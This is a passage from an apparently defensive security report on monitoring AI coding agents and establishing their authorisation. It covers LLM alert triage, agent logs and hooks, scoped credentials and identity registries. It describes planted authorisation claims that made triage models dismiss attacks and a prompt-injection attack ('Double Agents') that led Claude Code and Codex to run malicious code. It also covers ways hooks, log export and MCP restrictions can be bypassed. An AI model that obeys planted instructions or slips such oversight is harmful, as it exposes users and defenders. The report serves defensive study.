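The detector first combined signals into alerts. A model then read each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and company records about the people and machines involved. It could close the alert or leave it for an analyst. Canale counted an attack as lost if the model closed every alert about it:

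| Triage method | False alarms from look-alikes a day | Detected attacks lost (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 16.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a smaller model | 2.0 | 17 |
| The same model with limits on what it could close | 3.3 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 | 2.7 | 12 |
| Gemini 4, with rare severe alerts sent straight to analysts | 0.7 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 as an agent that looked up further records | 3.3 | 9 |

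The models removed 79% to 96% of the look-alike alarms, but also 23% to 44% of the attacks the detector had found. This is a poor trade if a missed attack does serious damage. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* points out that a closed alert may receive no further review, whereas a wrongly escalated one takes some of an analyst's time.

Fixed limits helped most when the detector feeding the model was also better. In Canale's complete system, high-risk alerts went directly to analysts, and the model could close the rest only if its stated confidence was at least 90%. Across three simulated runs, Gemini 4 reduced total false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and missed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its decision. It missed four on three new runs, so the first result was partly luck.

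Crude instructions hidden in the logs rarely worked, but plausible claims of authorisation, written into fields that an attacker controls, led the models to dismiss more attacks. A safer system would look for the approval in a record that the person under investigation can't edit.

Letting the model act on its verdicts made the response faster, but the system contained fewer attacks. When it could isolate an account or machine automatically, it contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes. When a person reviewed every alert, it contained 32 in a median of 28.7 minutes. The automatic version took 16 actions a day, and two of them affected legitimate users whose activity resembled an attack, such as an engineer isolated during an incident.

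The rate of two mistakes in 16 comes from a simulated company of 200 people that suffered about 49 attacks a day. A real company of that size might go months without an attack. If its legitimate work resembled the simulation's, it would still have about two wrongful isolations a day, with almost no correct ones to justify them.

When Canale withheld company records such as a person's role, team and usual hours, the smaller model's triage kept 21% of all attacks, down from 30%, and false alarms did not fall. A model judging the session on the Mac would have needed to know who owned the dashboard and whether anyone had permission to publish it. It could look these up only if the company had recorded them.

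## Can authorised agent work be identified in advance?

An analyst looking at the developer's Mac would have needed a record of who asked for the public link. A company can create such records before or during an agent's work, rather than reconstruct the authorisation afterwards. These range from a label that any program can copy to a credential that works only for one approved task. Stronger records are harder to fake, but even the strongest can't show that the agent is still doing what its user wanted.

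### Markers and signatures

The simplest record is a marker, such as a piece of text or an environment variable that an agent leaves on the programs it starts. A detector can use it to separate agent activity from other activity with little effort. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company records its own developers' use of Cursor. The company's script uses markers to distinguish Cursor's editor from the command-line version. The editor is based on Microsoft's VS Code and passes several VS Code variables to the programs it starts, while the command-line version sets none of them.

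Environment variables are easy to inherit or copy. That would be a problem if a rule used the label to suppress alerts, but it hardly matters here because the label only sorts log entries.

A verified signature on the agent's program is better evidence than its name, because malware renamed to look like Claude Code would fail the check. But the signature identifies only the software, not whoever is directing it, and every genuine copy has the same signature, whether or not the company allowed it on that machine. To check whether the company allowed it, a detector would need a separate list of approved agents, users and machines.

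### Joining the request, the decision and the command

Endpoint telemetry records an agent's task as short-lived shells and separate connections. The agent's log can link them, because the harness tracks which request led to which command. Anthropic's *Monitoring* documents the identifiers Claude Code uses for this. Every event that follows from one user request carries the same `prompt.id`. Each tool call also has a `tool_use_id`, which appears on both the permission decision and the result.

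For the failing web server, the records of one command might look like this (the identifiers are invented):

| Record | Where it comes from | Identifiers | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Agent's log | Prompt A | Find out why the website returns errors |
| Permission decision | Agent's log | Prompt A, call 7 | The user approved the call once |
| Tool result | Agent's log | Prompt A, call 7 | The database test ran and succeeded |
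| Process start | Endpoint telemetry | Process and parent numbers | A shell started a database program |

The identifiers join the first three records but not the fourth. A defender could match the process by time, with the risk of error that Wong and Chen demonstrated. Claude Code's tracing feature, which is in beta and off by default, offers a more exact method. It gives each shell command a `TRACEPARENT` environment variable that identifies the tool call that started the command. If the endpoint product records environment variables, the defender can look up the value in the agent's trace. Programs that the shell starts will normally inherit the variable.

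A marker whose value must match a record the defender already holds is better than fixed text, but an intruder who can read the environment of a real agent's process could still copy the value.

The permission decision adds information that endpoint telemetry lacks. Anthropic lists several possible sources for a decision, including a one-time approval by the user, a hook, and `config`, which means that Claude Code decided without asking. The event doesn't show why Claude Code didn't ask. The organisation's central policy might have allowed the command, the user might have approved similar commands earlier in the session, or the agent might have been running in bypass mode.

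A separate event records changes of permission mode. The command line on the developer's Mac didn't show whether anyone switched to bypass mode during the session, but this event could have. Newer versions of Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, also include the permission mode in the decisions they report, along with the result from the automatic classifier that reviews actions. Cowork denies the call if the classifier can't run.

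Companies can distribute permission rules centrally. If those rules forbid bypass mode, no approved session should use it, so a log entry showing that mode is a much stronger warning sign than a bypass flag on an ordinary developer's machine. Someone may have removed the central settings, or the settings may never have reached the machine that logged the entry.

Codex similarly logs the user's prompt, the decision on each tool call and the result, all with the same conversation identifier (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*). A conversation can contain several requests, so that identifier alone links actions to a request less precisely than Claude Code's `prompt.id`.

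Security products can then store these records with the rest of a company's telemetry. Elastic's *Claude Code* integration files tool results as process events and permission decisions as access-management events, which makes them easier to search alongside endpoint data. The categories are approximate, since a tool result can describe a file read that started no process.

An agent's log is easy to lose if the company doesn't manage the settings. Claude Code lets a company fix the address it sends events to, and then ignores any other address a developer sets. But a developer can still turn off the export unless the company also fixes the setting that enables it, and an intruder with the developer's account could presumably do the same. Even a complete log won't expose an intruder who types requests into the agent.

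### Hooks that report before an action runs

A hook is a program that the harness runs at a chosen point in the agent's work. Before Cursor runs a shell command, for example, it can send a description of the command to the hook and wait for an answer. The hook can allow the command, deny it or make Cursor ask the user.

Elastic's hook always allows the action and then writes a log entry that includes the user, machine, session, model and command or file path. The company wanted to observe its agents without slowing its developers. In the two months after the May 2026 rollout, it collected more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines, or about 200 per machine per day. There were fewer actions than events, since a single shell command can trigger one hook before it runs and two more afterwards.

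File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one. This matters to anyone who relies on command-line rules, because an agent's built-in file tool can read a password without starting a program, as in Griggs's tests of file creation. A hook still reports the read. Elastic found that agents read settings files containing credentials all the time, so one such read means little. Elastic suggests that 20 reads in an hour from outside the project folder would deserve attention on a machine that normally has about four a day. This threshold is a reasonable starting point, but Elastic gives no false-alarm rate for it.

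The hook can also fail silently. By default, Cursor goes ahead with an action if the hook crashes, although a company can set it to block the action instead. During Elastic's rollout, the deployment software reported success everywhere while machines sent no events, because Cursor reads its hook settings only when it starts. Elastic now prompts developers to restart Cursor.

A developer with administrator rights can remove the hook, and on a Mac the user can edit the local log before the collector sends it. Elastic therefore treats missing events from an active machine as a signal. Endpoint telemetry can make this check more precise. If it shows that Cursor started a shell but there is no matching hook event, somebody may have disabled the hook. Innocent explanations include a crashed script or a Cursor window opened before the rollout.

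### A separate identity for the agent

Even with logs and hooks, most agents still sign in as their users. Anthropic says Claude Code's own events also carry the developer's identity, but if the developer signs in with a plain API key, the events carry only a random installation number and a session number. The company using Claude Code then has to add the person's name itself.

In the cloud, a company can give the agent its own role, which is a set of permissions that a user or program takes on temporarily. AWS recommends making agent roles narrower than the equivalent roles for people and tagging them as agent roles. A detector can then build a baseline from the agent's activity alone, and the company can disable the agent without locking out its user.

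With an off-the-shelf coding agent, however, the developer usually chooses which credentials it uses, and the easiest choice is often the developer's own broad role. The company can limit that role's permissions, but this would also restrict the developer.

AWS can distinguish requests made through its own MCP servers from direct requests by the marks those servers add, which AWS says callers can't forge. CloudTrail shows the server's name in the three fields that normally show the caller, network address and client software, but only if the company has turned on data event logging. A company can also write a policy that lets a developer delete stored files directly but blocks the same deletion through one of these servers. An organisation can also block every request that comes through them.

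Such a policy might lead the agent to use another route, such as a shell command with the developer's keys, which bypasses both the restriction and the mark. The reliable fix is to ensure that no credentials the agent can reach permit the deletion.

A company that runs its own MCP server has to mark AI sessions itself. When the server assumes a role, it can attach tags, such as one that identifies the session as an AI's. CloudTrail records the tags at that moment, and the defender uses the session name to link them to later requests. The tags are only as trustworthy as the server's code, since a modified server could omit or change them.

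According to AWS's *Logging using CloudTrail*, CloudTrail also logs when a user authorises an agent program to connect, and each access token that AWS then issues or refreshes. These records show who connected the agent, but not which tasks that person intended it to do.

An agent's identity is harder to establish when it contacts another organisation. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) propose that agents carry a lasting identifier with a cryptographic signature and a description of who operates them and what they may do. The receiving organisation would check the identifier against a registry.

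In their invented example, a hospital's agent has permission to submit insurance claims but also starts requesting a patient's past records. The insurer notices that this is outside the declared scope, blocks the agent and contacts the hospital, which finds that a malicious prompt had diverted it. The insurer can detect the misuse because the agent tries to do something it has no permission to do. If the prompt had told it to submit false claims, its identifier and scope would have looked correct.

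### Credentials for one approved task

The strongest record is a credential that exists only because someone approved a particular piece of work. AWS describes the technical part. Each time an agent uses a tool, its code can request temporary credentials with an extra policy attached. The agent gets only the permissions that appear in both the role and the extra policy, so the policy can only narrow the role's permissions. The credentials in the AWS example last an hour.

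AWS limits these credentials by tool, but a company could also tie them to a work ticket. Suppose the failing web server runs on AWS. The administrator opens a ticket, and a service outside the agent's control checks the approval, then issues one-hour credentials, tagged with the ticket number, for reading the server's log and database settings.

With this arrangement, a detector can find the ticket for any session and alert on requests outside the permitted scope. A stolen credential also stops working within the hour. The service that issues the credentials must set the limits, because if the model could choose them, planted instructions might cause it to request broader access.

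The main practical problem is that repairs are unpredictable. If the cause turns out to be a network rule, the agent needs more permissions, which the administrator has to approve. Frequent interruptions would probably lead people to approve everything or grant broad access from the start. The method is also difficult to use with a coding agent whose code the company doesn't control. The company can put the credential request in its own MCP server, but the developer's permanent keys have to be out of the agent's reach, or the agent can use them in a shell command and bypass the server.

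Even a well-designed credential can be misused within the task. An agent permitted to read the database password can still send it to the wrong place.

### A valid agent with planted instructions

In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, showed that an agent with a valid identity can still do harm. *Double Agents* describes an attack that turns agents against their users during defensive work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, a user only had to ask Claude Code or Codex to review another organisation's open-source code, a commonly recommended way to look for security problems. Instructions planted in the project then led the agent to run malicious code on the user's machine.

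ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* reports that the attack worked on standard configurations of both agents, in modes that approve commands without asking the user. The researchers tested three Claude models and GPT-5.5. This proof of concept shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed against other projects or later models.

None of the identity checks would have flagged this session. The agent was the vendor's own program, and its user had asked for the review. A separate account or one-hour credential would also have been valid. The agent's log could link the request to the harmful command, but running a project's code can be a normal part of reviewing it, so the mismatch might not be obvious.

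Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that an identifier alone can't distinguish a compromised agent from a sound one. They add that current methods are better at verifying who issued or operates an agent than what it does while it runs. An agent's behaviour changes as it calls tools and reads new material, so a check at the start soon goes out of date.

Identity still helps limit the damage. An agent that reviews unfamiliar code doesn't need cloud keys or the user's saved passwords, so the company can run it in an isolated environment with neither. The malicious code would then have much less to steal. A good log would also let an investigator find other agents that had reviewed the same project.

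### What the logs reveal about employees

The more a log says about the purpose of a command, the more it reveals about the person who asked for it. Claude Code's export has several levels of detail, all off by default:

| What the company turns on | What a defender gains | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | The purpose of the work | Private questions and pasted secrets |
| Tool details | Full commands, file paths and MCP tool names | Passwords in commands |
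| Tool content | What the agent read before it acted | Source code and the contents of password files |
| Full model requests and responses | Nearly the whole conversation | All of the above |

When planted instructions have diverted an agent, the most useful evidence is often the text that contained them, and capturing that text requires one of the last two levels. But on the failing web server, the same setting could copy the database password into the company's log system, even if the password never appeared on a command line.

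Elastic collects command lines, file paths and tool names but not prompts, file contents or model responses. It told employees what it would collect before the rollout and reports no objections to the principle. It also hides the records from its general security staff and gives full access only to the small team that runs the system. This protects developers, but an analyst with an urgent alert may first have to find someone on that team.

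Each log entry also keeps the original data that Cursor sent to the hook, which could weaken the promise. Elastic values this data because it includes new fields as soon as Cursor adds them, but if a future version of Cursor sent prompts or file contents, the log could start collecting those too. A script that saved only a fixed list of fields would be safer, though it would sometimes miss useful information.

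A sensible compromise is to collect the metadata centrally and leave the full transcript on the developer's machine until investigators need it. Claude Code deletes old transcripts after 30 days by default, so this works only if someone notices the problem within a month. The intruders in Microsoft's SesameOp case had been on the network for several months. A longer retention period would help, but it would leave more data exposed and, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues note for identity records, may conflict with European rules on keeping personal data to a minimum.

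### Agents outside the scheme

These records all depend on the agent taking part. An intruder who runs a model on private hardware has no reason to register it, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect most such agents to remain unidentified. Agents that work through an ordinary browser are also hard to cover, because a website may be unable to tell them from people. Even an approved product can go unrecorded. For example, Elastic sends its hooks to Linux machines through its company Cursor account, so they don't reach a developer who signs in with a personal account.

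A missing identifier can itself be a signal, but its value depends on how many legitimate agents have one. In an invented example, one of 10,000 sessions is malicious, and 95% of the legitimate sessions carry a valid identifier. The malicious session has a 60% chance of carrying one as well, because the intruder may be using or diverting a registered agent:

| Share of legitimate sessions with an identifier | Probability of misuse if it is valid | Probability of misuse if it is missing |
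|---|---|---|
| 95% | About 1 in 16,000 | About 1 in 1,250 |
| 99.9% | About 1 in 17,000 | About 1 in 26 |

A valid identifier barely lowers the probability of misuse from the original 1 in 10,000. A missing identifier becomes worth investigating only when almost every legitimate agent is registered. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that identifiers would be useful well before then, and suggest that a missing one could trigger stricter logging or lower limits on requests. That seems right, because those responses take far less effort than an analyst's investigation.

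Near-complete registration will take a lot of work. Using hooks, Elastic found more than 300 different MCP servers in use, and 86% of them had only one or two users. Before it rolled out the hooks, the company's list contained only the servers that people remembered to mention. A company in that position would have to review around 260 little-used servers, or block them and interrupt the people who rely on them.
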